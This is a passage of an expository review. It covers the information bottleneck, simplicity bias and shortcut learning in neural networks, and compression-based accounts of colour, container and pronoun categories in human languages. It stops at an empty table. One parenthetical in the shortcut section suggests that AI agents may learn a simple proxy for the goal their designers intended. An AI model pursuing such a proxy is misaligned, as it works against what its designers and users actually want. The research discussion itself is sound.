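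Better estimators could not have settled this, because where the true value is constant or infinite, every finite, changing estimate depends on an assumed noise level or bin width, and two estimators can disagree because they assume different noise. Saxe and colleagues made this point with linear networks, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. For Gaussian inputs and a fixed amount of assumed noise, a formula gives the information in these networks exactly. The networks learned to imitate another linear network, and they did not compress. Their information followed similar paths in a setting where they predicted new examples well and in one where they overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the original patterns compressed steadily while they overfitted. Compression and good generalisation can therefore occur separately, which fits the corrected bound of Kawaguchi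 and colleagues, where compressing the representation is only one way to generalise.

Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the explanation that random wandering of the weights causes compression. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set and so has no randomness, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The change from agreeing to disagreeing gradients also appeared in networks that never compressed. The reasoning has a gap too, because random wandering might spread the weights widely across repeated training runs without making it uncertain which input produced a given activity. A single run can end with weights that preserve the input perfectly.

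Their last experiment is the most relevant to abstractions. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the correct answer and 70 were noise, and measured the network's information about each set separately. Its total information about the inputs showed no compression phase. Its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning from the relevant ones. A network can therefore become more selective without any drop in total information. The training did not reward compression. Weights on the noise inputs make predictions worse, so reducing the error is enough to shrink them.

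### Noise that belongs to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the constant value by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. This noise made I(X;Z) finite and allowed it to change. Small amounts of noise did little harm to accuracy. A digit-recognition network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 averaged 50 errors on held-out digits, the same as a network without noise.

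They first analyzed a single tanh neuron with four possible inputs: −3, −1 and 1, which share one label, and 3, which has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output, which carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if the noise is small enough that all four can be told apart, the output carries 2 bits. As the weight grows further, tanh pushes the outputs for the three inputs that share a label toward −1. When two of these outputs merge, the information falls to 1.5 bits, and when the third joins them, it falls to 0.81 bits, the amount in a three-to-one split. With larger noise, the three are never distinguishable, so the information only rises. Whether the neuron shows a compression phase while learning this rule therefore depends on the amount of noise.

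The 12-bit network behaved the same way. With tanh and noise of 0.005, the information in the fifth layer rose until epoch 28. Around epoch 80 the patterns began to cluster, mostly with others of the same label, and the information dropped. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained a version with a penalty that kept the weights from pushing neurons to their extremes. Compression and the tight clusters almost vanished, yet accuracy on new patterns was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. In the compressing network, the test loss (a measure of error that also takes confidence into account) began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing.

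In a noiseless network, the binned measure falls when activities cluster into fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring this clustering. The binned measure is limited even for that purpose, because it saturates in large layers. In their network for handwritten digits, the binned information stayed almost at its maximum with only two bins per neuron. Distances between activities showed the clustering more clearly. In the last two layers, the typical distance between two digits of the same class was already distinct from the distance between digits of different classes after one epoch. Clusters can therefore form while every input remains distinguishable from every other.

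### Exact counts in low-precision networks

Lorenzen and colleagues made the quantity meaningful in another way, by training networks that round each neuron's output to one of 256 levels (8 bits) before passing it on. If two inputs give the same rounded activity, no later layer can separate them, so any measured loss of information is real. Because the number of possible states is finite, one can count the bits exactly.

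They trained the 12-bit network 50 times with each activation function. With tanh, information about the input rose and then fell in the output layer and the last hidden layer, while it stayed nearly constant in the earlier layers. With ReLU, this information fell only in the output layer. Both sides in the dispute were therefore partly right. Some of the original compression is real, not a product of binning, but it doesn't occur in every layer or with every activation function. A fall in the output layer is the least surprising kind, since that layer only has to give the label.

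The results for handwritten digits fit the theory less well. Lorenzen and colleagues trained one ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 neurons to 8, 4 and 2. It showed small compression phases but reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and all their layers except the last kept nearly all the information about the input image, even with 8-bit rounding.

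The wider literature is just as divided. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews it and concludes that the compression visible in information planes is often geometric, meaning that activations move closer together, and does not necessarily involve a loss of information. Drawing on this review, Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv has studies in both of the first two groups, because his later work with Alemi on infinitely wide networks found no compression phase. The thesis defends the original claim with studies such as Darlow and Storkey's, which reported compression in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. It also cites Goldfeld and colleagues as having seen compression with ReLU, but their appendix reports almost none in the ReLU version of the 12-bit network.

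Results from a newer estimator did not support the general claim either. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov and colleagues (2023) compressed the inputs and each layer's activity to four numbers each to make the information easier to estimate. They then tracked a noisy classifier through training and saw no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of times the information rose and fell seemed to differ between layers, although the first change from rising to falling coincided with a faster drop in the error.

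### Measuring synergy instead

One response is to change the quantity. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, rebuild the theory around synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. Let Y be 1 when exactly one of two random binary digits is 1. Either digit alone says nothing about Y, but the two together determine it. For N features, Westphal and colleagues define

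Syn = I(X;Y) − average over i of [ I(X without feature i; Y) + I(feature i; Y) ]

In the example this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If Y copies the first digit, the average is 1 and the synergy is zero.

They argue that, of two functions that fit noisy training data equally well, the more synergistic one depends less on the noise alone and should generalise better. In ResNets of eight depths, greater synergy between the image and the random cropping and flipping used in training was associated with a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.79). They then replaced the bottleneck's I(X;Z) with a term based on how the input features combine to give correct outputs. When they reran the 12-bit experiment with five activation functions, they found a compression phase for all five using the new term, but only for tanh using the old one.

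This makes the phases more regular, but it does not show that ReLU layers discard information about their inputs. The new term instead measures how the whole network uses its inputs, and it yields one path per training run, so it cannot show what an individual layer merges. Westphal and colleagues also still estimate the term by binning, and they rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the falls are.

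### Tight clusters with more information

Goldfeld and colleagues had found that information fell as clusters tightened within a training run. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks with tighter clusters also retain less information. They trained around 500 models, using eight architectures and five datasets of images and news text. Half of the set-ups used a conditional entropy bottleneck, a training method that penalises the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y) and learns how much noise to add to each representation. The others used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a random number close to 1. They proved that Gaussian dropout makes the information finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, extending an earlier proof for ReLU.

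The measure of clustering was the variance within classes divided by the squared distance between class centres, so a small ratio means tight, well-separated clusters. Models with tighter clusters tended to keep more information about their inputs. The rank correlation between the ratio and the information was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data for the bottleneck models, and −0.46 on training data for the dropout models. If tight clusters meant few bits, these correlations would be positive. The relation was also unstable, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three sets of dropout models.

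Their toy model explains how this can happen. Each class has a centre, the encoder places the inputs of that class around it with some spread, and noise then blurs each placement. In one dimension, the information that the representation keeps about an input beyond its class is

½ log₂(1 + spread / noise)

where both quantities are variances. The tightness of the cluster depends on their sum, while the information depends on their ratio. Some invented numbers make the difference plain:

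| Case | Spread | Noise | Bits kept beyond the class | Total variance within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Inputs placed closer together | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 |
| More noise | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Closer together, with less noise | 0.03 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.032 |

Adding noise halves the number of bits the representation keeps and loosens the cluster. Placing the inputs closer together while reducing the noise gives the tightest cluster in the table, but the representation keeps as many bits as it had at the start.

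Something like the last row probably happened in the bottleneck models. When Adilova and colleagues gave more weight to accurate classification, clusters became tighter and the information went up, as expected if the models also learned to add less noise. This is consistent with the results of Goldfeld and colleagues, who held the noise fixed, so that a smaller spread did mean fewer bits. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a model generalises influences both cluster tightness and information, but they have not tested this. They also warn that estimates in high-dimensional layers can depend heavily on the estimator. Still, their results show that neither a low bit count nor tight clusters can be used as a stand-in for the other.

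### Clusters that follow the labels

Clustering by class is the more robust finding, appearing in both noisy and noiseless classifiers. In its extreme form, called neural collapse, the last hidden layer maps all images of a class to nearly the same point and spaces the classes' points evenly. Adilova and colleagues note that collapse makes classes easy to separate, but that networks can generalise well without it. Reversible networks are designed so that a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. They have very little capacity for collapse, yet generalise as well as the best conventional networks.

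This finding is weak evidence that compression determines which abstractions networks learn, because the experimenters supplied the groups. If one network is trained to sort photographs by species and another to sort the same photographs by season, and both collapse, the first will group them by species and the second by season. We could predict that from the labels without measuring compression. Collapse also doesn't show how a network recognises its classes. In the water-bird example, a network that detects bills and one that detects backgrounds could collapse the training photographs to the same two points.

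Researchers have also reported falling information in networks that learn without class labels, which have no ready-made groups to collapse onto. Shwartz-Ziv writes that Darlow and Storkey saw a short rise and then a longer fall in autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input. Conklin and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models. But the total amount of information does not show which inputs the network merged. Finding that out requires tracking the information about a particular feature, as Saxe and colleagues did with their 70 irrelevant inputs. They could do this because they had built the task themselves.

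## Experiments on which feature a network picks when several fit the data

Saxe and colleagues could track their 70 irrelevant inputs because they had decided in advance which inputs mattered. Other researchers have built tasks in which several features predict the label, to find out which one a network uses. The network usually uses the simplest, which is an instance of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when several fit the data. In these experiments, the network compresses the function it learns. Some experimenters measure its complexity by how repetitive its outputs are, others by how many straight cuts it needs to separate the classes or by how many bits it takes to learn under a prequential code.

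### Functions that random networks compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for this bias in untrained networks. Their network took seven binary digits and returned one. A function of this kind gives an output for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, enough to compute nearly all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen in ten billion draws if all functions were equally likely. The researchers estimated that the probabilities ranged over 39 orders of magnitude.

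They scored each function's list of answers with a Lempel–Ziv measure, a relative of the method behind zip files. A list made of repeating pieces gets a low score, and a list without any pattern gets a high one. All the common functions had low scores. The probabilities also went along with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. This agrees with an upper bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity,

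P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, K̃(f) is a computable score that stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound works in one direction only. It rules out a complicated function that comes up often, but it allows a simple function that hardly ever does, so it can't single out one simple function from the rest.

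Testing whether a bias in random networks contributes to the success of trained ones requires weakening the bias and seeing whether accuracy falls. This is difficult in ReLU networks, where the bias barely changes whatever starting weights one chooses. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used tanh networks, where a wider spread of random starting weights makes the bias weaker. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing among them at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

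Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, as in the strongly biased network. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions that are 100 bits more complex are, taken together, about a million times as likely.

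Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the functions learned in training would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability in the untrained network by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training set. The result closely matched the spread of complexities in trained networks. This method doesn't predict which function a network will learn, and networks trained on the same target from different random weights learned many different functions.

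The evidence from images is less direct. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution and adding layers both led to more errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the MNIST tests, wider weight distributions also made untrained networks more likely to compute complicated functions. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the probability of fitting the data for networks this large, so they argue from the resemblance to the small network's results. They also expect gradient descent to add useful biases that random sampling would miss, especially in learning features.

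Sterkenburg and colleagues count this work among the explanations that assume simple functions suit the data. One justification they suggest is that people collect and sort data in a way that leaves simple patterns in it. If they are right, some of the apparent match between networks and the world is a match between networks and the people who made the datasets, and the categories those people had in mind may be simple partly because of the sorting.

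### One simple feature among many complex ones

A bias towards simple functions has a cost when the data contain a better but more complicated feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this precise by counting straight cuts. Each of their synthetic examples was a list of 50 numbers. In the first number, one class was always negative and the other always positive, so a single cut at zero separated them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, which takes four cuts. Any of the 50 was enough to give the right label every time. (The researchers then rotated the data, so that no feature lined up with a single input.)

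To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. When they shuffled the one simple feature, the network's accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features together changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and so did a network given 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, and did so to 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simple one.

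They found the same thing with pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, with a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although a network given only the vehicles could tell them apart 95.4% of the time. A network that used every feature would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to disturb many features at once. These networks lacked that protection, and two common remedies didn't provide it. Averaging several networks helped a little, but the average still ignored the complex features, as did networks trained on deliberately disturbed examples.

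Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer and data with one single-cut feature, one three-band feature and random noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the simple feature are far larger than those on the complex one, which have hardly changed from their starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that this line of work relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a definition and show that networks with one hidden layer have the bias under it.

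The results of these experiments match what compression predicts. Every candidate rule fits the labels perfectly, as with the water birds that were always photographed on water, so the shortest rule compresses the data best, however large the dataset is.

### Shortcuts in photographs and X-rays

Ordinary datasets can present the same kind of choice unintentionally. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from many fields and defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source but fails when conditions change. Networks trained on photographs of cows in pastures failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on those from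 new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

Animals do it too. A researcher told the team about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint. (Agents that learn a simple proxy for the goal their designers intended may be another case.)

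The texture experiments that Geirhos and colleagues had published two years earlier fit this pattern. In one, they trained a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of an animal. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. On the repainted photographs, where texture was useless, the figures were 10.0% for this network and 79.0% for the ResNet. Small patches therefore contain most of what a network needs to do well on ImageNet, and a network under pressure to keep its rule short might well learn only local detail.

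In later tests by Burgert and colleagues, standard networks depended more on local shape than on texture, which weakens that reading. Neither team measured how many bits a texture rule or a shape rule takes. The experiments with photographs show that networks use features people would not choose, and many of these features were called "simple" only after networks were found to use them. Some are not simple to a person. The 2020 review describes fine patterns that networks use to classify images but that are almost invisible to the human eye.

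### Measuring each feature's cost in bits

Marty and colleagues measured code lengths in bits. They treat a network as if it chose the rule with the shortest two-part code for its N training examples.

The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5 or not. Marty and colleagues divided the images at random into two groups, which they call environments, and coloured the digits. In one environment low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were the other way round. They used two main set-ups:

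| Set-up | Colour rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour against shape: three quarters of the images in one environment | right 75% of the time | always right | no watermarks |
| Shape against watermark: equal environments, 15% of labels flipped | no better than guessing | right 85% of the time | always right |

The watermark was a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge of the image, and each environment had its own bank of 50 random patterns. The watermark alone doesn't predict the label, and neither does the colour when the environments are equal. Together they determine the label, because the watermark identifies the environment and the relation between colour and label depends on the environment. Marty and colleagues had flipped some labels, which made the digit misleading on those examples. The colour follows the flipped labels, so a rule that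 combines watermark and colour is correct there too. To use this rule, a network has to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns. A person sorting the images would use the digit and ignore the watermark.

To measure the description length of each rule, Marty and colleagues made a separate dataset for each feature and shuffled everything else. They trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples of each dataset and recorded how well the networks predicted new labels. The regret on this learning curve is the rule's description length. For the other part of the code, they measured how many bits per label the single-feature networks needed on held-out images from the original mixture. They also allowed for half-learned rules, such as ones that capture only the rough geometry of the digits. These have shorter descriptions but predict less well.

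This gave them a predicted switching point. To find the observed one, they trained networks on the full mixture at many sizes, shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point is the size at which shuffling the new feature starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Across all the variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and their values were also close.

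The point at which networks switched features also moved as the theory predicts. Noisier colours led networks to switch to shape with fewer examples, and noisier digits led them to switch to watermarks with fewer. Larger banks of watermarks, which take more bits to memorise, delayed the switch. Contrary to the theory, in which an ideal compressor switches features all at once, the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

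### More data and a different feature

Suppose a shape rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule but saves 0.3 bits on every label. Its total description length becomes shorter than the colour rule's after 3,000 / 0.3 = 10,000 examples. A watermark rule that takes another 12,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.2 bits per label has a shorter total than the shape rule after 12,000 / 0.2 = 60,000 examples. The totals below use invented figures for the rules themselves.

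| | Colour rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the rule | 200 | 3,200 | 15,200 |
| Bits per label | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total for 5,000 examples | **4,200** | 5,700 | 16,700 |
| Total for 40,000 examples | 32,200 | **23,200** | 27,200 |
| Total for 100,000 examples | 80,200 | 53,200 | **45,200** |

When only the amount of data changes, the same compression pressure, with the same measure of length, selects colour, then shape, then watermarks. So to predict which abstraction a network will form, we need to know how much data it has and how well each feature predicts in that data, as well as each feature's description length and the fact that networks compress.

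Marty and colleagues call the lower threshold N_min and the upper one N_max. Between them, the network uses the digit's shape, the feature that still works when colours and watermarks change. They measured N_min in the task with colour and shape and N_max in the task with watermarks, so this window combines results from two experiments. The window doesn't have to exist. If the watermark rule in the table took only 4,200 bits to describe, its total would drop below the colour rule's at 8,000 examples, and the shape rule would never have the shortest total.

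Below N_min, it is reasonable to hope that more data will bring a network's concepts closer to ours, but above N_max, more data moves the network away from the digit and towards a rule that no person would use. Marty and colleagues note that limiting the training data can therefore keep a network from learning such rules. N_min can also be very large when a shortcut is nearly perfect. If shape saved only 0.01 bits per label, the crossover would come at 300,000 examples. This may partly explain the 2020 review's observation that shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by some orders of magnitude.

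One result from Shah and colleagues seems to contradict this. They made the simple feature right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. When trained on the complex features alone, with the same number of examples, they reached 100%. One might expect a good compressor to have switched to the complex features.

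But the complex features may save too few bits to make up for the bits used while learning them. The noise made the simple feature useless for only a tenth of the examples, those whose value fell in a narrow band around zero. A rule that uses the simple feature outside that band and guesses inside it needs 1 bit for each label in the band, or 0.1 bits per label on average, so the complex features can save at most that much. If a network has to guess, at 1 bit per label, until it has seen the n examples it needs to learn the complex features' bands, the regret is about n bits. The complex rule then has the shorter total only if n is less than about a tenth of the training set. Shah and colleagues showed that the whole training set was enough to learn the bands, which is a much weaker condition.

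The result is compatible with compression but isn't evidence for it. The networks fitted between 98% and 100% of their training labels, so they must have memorised many of the examples inside the band. Another explanation is that once the simple feature fits most of the examples, too little error remains to push the weights towards the complex features. Pezeshki and colleagues, whom Marty and colleagues cite, call an effect of this kind gradient starvation. The two explanations differ on larger datasets, where only compression requires an eventual switch to the complex features.

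### Simple for which learner?

Because the prequential code depends on the learner, "simple" in these results partly means "easy for this network", and the claim that networks use simple features risks meaning only that networks learn what they learn easily. This is the dependence on a description language again, with the network as the language. Geirhos and colleagues showed how much the learner matters by training a fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes its output largely independent of where an object is.

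Some parts of a dataset can be simpler for a model than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can make a model perform worse on some groups than on others, even when the groups are of equal size and there is no obvious shortcut. The disparity depends on how complex each group is for the model, which may differ from how complex it looks to a person.

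The best reply to the charge of circularity is that Marty and colleagues measured each feature's complexity on separate networks, which had no choice of features. The theory also predicted roughly the number of examples at which networks switch features. From knowing only that colour is easier than shape, you could predict which feature a network will use first, but not whether it will switch at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Some rankings also seem to hold for several kinds of network. For example, Shah and colleagues' fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all picked the same feature.

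The reply does not exclude a simpler rule, which is that a network uses whichever feature, on its own, would give the best predictions after N examples. In the invented example, suppose that a network learning from shape alone guesses for the first 6,400 examples and then suddenly learns the shape rule. Its regret is 6,400 × 0.5 = 3,200 bits, as in the table. From then on it predicts better than a network that uses colour, so the simpler rule predicts a switch at 6,400 examples. Compression predicts a switch at 10,000, because the shape rule first has to make up for the bits lost while the network was guessing. Marty and colleagues compared their networks with the predictions of compression but not with those of the simpler rule. The correlation might not distinguish between the two, since noisier colours would make both predicted switches earlier. The closeness of the points to the line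 of equality is better evidence for compression, although the estimates are noisy and nobody has yet tested the simpler rule against them.

To predict which rule another network will learn, researchers have to measure again how many bits each rule takes in that network. Pretraining also changes these numbers. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network which has already learned from varied data holds many useful distinctions in its weights, so a complex rule takes fewer additional bits and becomes worthwhile with fewer examples. They present this as a reason why pretraining helps, but pretraining could equally reduce the bits needed for an unwanted rule if the earlier data contained the distinctions that rule relies on.

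The experiments were also small. Marty and colleagues had to train a network from scratch at every dataset size to draw one cost curve, and computing limits kept them to 32-by-32-pixel images and networks with two hidden layers. They could shuffle a digit's colour without changing its shape, but in a photograph of a bird, the edges of the feathers belong to both the texture and the outline, so neither can be shuffled without changing the other. Marty and colleagues expect that when features overlap like this and each is only partly predictive, even an ideal compressor would blend several instead of choosing one.

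## Evidence from human languages that categories compress efficiently

Things outside the laboratory normally have overlapping features, and speakers of every language have sorted them into categories. Their vocabularies let researchers test compression on categories that no experimenter designed. Languages also categorize the same things differently. English, for example, has separate words for green and blue, while some languages have one word for both. In this research, the input is a meaning in a speaker's mind and the summary is a single word.

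### A speaker, a word and a listener

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat naming as a game for two players. The speaker has a colour in mind but perceives it imprecisely, so the meaning m is a probability distribution that is highest at that colour and lower for similar ones. The speaker picks a word w with probability q(w|m). The listener hears only the word and reconstructs an average of the meanings it could stand for, weighted by how likely each one is:

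m̂(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

Here u is a colour and the sum runs over meanings. The complexity of the vocabulary is I(M;W), the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits a word carries about the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

This is the information bottleneck, with the colour U as the relevance variable. Accuracy equals its maximum, I(M;U), minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's meaning and the listener's reconstruction.

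Suppose four equally common hues are arranged in a circle: red, yellow, green and blue. The speaker's meaning assigns probability 1/2 to the intended hue, 1/4 to each neighbour and 0 to the opposite hue.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for red and yellow, one for green and blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| One word for red and green, one for yellow and blue | 1 | 0 |
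| Four words | 2 | 0.5 |

The two-word vocabularies are equally complex, but only the one that groups neighbouring hues gives the listener any information. Its advantage comes entirely from the assumption about which hues people confuse.

### Colour names in 111 languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They added similar data for American English. For each language, q(w|m) was the share of speakers who used a word for a chip.

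Zaslavsky and colleagues placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space whose distances approximate the differences people see between colours. They represented each chip's meaning as a bell-shaped distribution in that space, about as wide as the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The model also requires a need distribution, p(m), which gives how often speakers want to communicate each colour. No direct record of this exists, so they estimated it from each language's naming data and averaged the results.

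They could then compute the best possible vocabulary for every β. Up to β = 1 it has one word for all colours, and as β grows the categories split until every chip has its own name. These vocabularies form the theoretical limit. To measure how far a language falls from it, they chose the β that makes the following quantity smallest:

ε = (the language's score − the best possible score) / β

The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, with only β varying between languages. It was 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour words instead of by bits. The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones more closely than under the earlier theory, with a dissimilarity of 0.18 compared with 0.47 (0 means identical).

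Estimating needs from colour names risks circularity. Zaslavsky and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each language against needs estimated from other languages, so that no language was fitted to itself. But the estimated needs could still reflect any feature that all human vocabularies share for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the model in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* and also found that languages cluster near the limit, towards its simpler end. The survey's languages have complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, whereas identifying one of 330 equally likely chips would take 8.4 bits.

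A stricter control keeps a language's categories but shifts them all around the colour chart by the same number of hue steps. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) made 39 such rotations of each language's system. For 93% of the languages, the real system was more efficient than all of its rotations. If the colour space were perfectly round and speakers needed to refer to every colour equally often, every rotation would be equally efficient. The real boundaries must therefore fit irregularities in the assumed space or needs, which is much more specific than grouping similar colours.

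### Containers, animals and pronouns

Household containers have no standard perceptual space, so *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) builds one from existing data. 65 Dutch speakers had sorted photographs of 192 containers into piles, and containers that often shared a pile counted as similar. Other participants had named the containers in Dutch, French or both.

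The shortfall from the limit was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French among people who spoke only one of the languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues also made 10,000 vocabularies per language by shuffling the containers among the names. Their average shortfalls were 0.29 for Dutch and 0.31 for French, and none beat the real vocabulary. The results were similar, though the fit was worse, when they treated every container as equally likely to need naming. But shuffling is a lenient control, since almost any vocabulary that groups similar containers should beat it. Dutch and French are also closely related. In addition, the optimal vocabulary for Dutch distinguishes two kinds of bottle (*bouteille* and *flacon*) that French distinguishes and Dutch does not.

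The same researchers derived a series of animal vocabularies by raising β, using meanings that combined perceptual and functional features. Brown had proposed in 1984, from data on 144 languages, that words for fish, birds and snakes come before words for mammals and for worms and insects. The series partly matched this order, though critics have questioned the accuracy of Brown's data.

Zaslavsky, Maldonado and Culbertson tested a social domain, personal pronouns, and reported in 2021 that pronoun systems come close to the limit of efficient compression. Mollica and colleagues reported the same that year for grammatical markers of number, tense and evidentiality (how the speaker knows something).

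### Vocabularies passed from person to person

People don't calculate the information bottleneck when they name colours, so something else must make their vocabularies near-optimal. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) looked for a cause with an iterated learning experiment, in which each participant learns from the previous participant's answers. They began by randomly dividing the 330 colour chips into two to six categories, each with a made-up name. The first participant saw a sample of chips with their names and then had to name all 330. The second participant learned from a sample of those answers, and so on for 13 generations. The random divisions became more regular and more like the colour systems of real languages.

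Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, reanalysed these data with the bottleneck model. Across generations, the vocabularies moved towards the theoretical limit and came to resemble the optimal systems there. In all but two chains, the final vocabulary was more efficient than each of 1,000 shuffled versions of itself. (Imel and Zaslavsky have since repeated the transmission experiment with language models in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*.)

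The participants already knew the colour words of their own language and may have drifted back towards them. Imel and colleagues therefore also reanalysed an experiment by Carr and colleagues that used Shepard circles, circles with a line drawn at some angle. The 64 circles came in eight sizes and eight angles. Each participant learned four made-up words from half of the circles, and a chain ended when two people in a row gave identical answers. Of 12 chains, eight ended with categories that depended only on the angle and two with categories that depended only on the size. The other two ended with no distinctions between circles.

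Again the vocabularies became more efficient over time. But to calculate efficiency, the researchers had to decide how much each feature contributes to the difference between two circles. They tried 11 weightings, recorded which made each chain look most efficient, and settled on 0.7 for angle and 0.3 for size. With that weighting, the two chains that sorted by size ended some distance from the limit. Those chains looked most efficient when angle had a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. Four equal groups carry 2 bits about the circle whether they divide it by angle or by size, so whether a chain looks efficient depends on a weighting that came from the participants' own behaviour.

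The participants never talked to each other, so nothing rewarded them for being informative. One might expect transmission alone to produce the easiest vocabulary to learn, a single word for everything. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have a built-in preference for informative categories, but accept that the experiments' design could also explain the result.

### Efficient vocabularies that no language has

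Many colour vocabularies near the limit do not look human, which suggests that efficiency alone does not determine the categories. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024) generated 800 artificial vocabularies, each by choosing between three and ten colour chips at random as typical examples and assigning nearby colours to each chip. Nearly all of these vocabularies came close to the limit, and on average they were more efficient than the real languages, but 38% of them were clearly unlike every language in the survey.

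This greatly weakens the inference from a vocabulary's efficiency to the particular categories it contains. Each vocabulary takes its colour similarities from CIELAB, and that seems to be enough to make it highly efficient. The exact optimum for a given β is more selective, but it doesn't always match real languages. The optimal three-word system differs in kind from those that real languages use.

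Carlsson and colleagues then asked which process would lead to the human systems. They simulated generations of two small neural networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker first learned from 300 colour-name pairs produced by the previous speaker. The two networks then played a game in which the listener guessed the colour from the speaker's word, and both received a larger reward the closer the guess was. After the game, the speaker named colours for the next generation to learn from. They ran the simulation for up to 250 generations, and also ran versions without the game or without the generations.

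| Process | Typical result |
|---|---|
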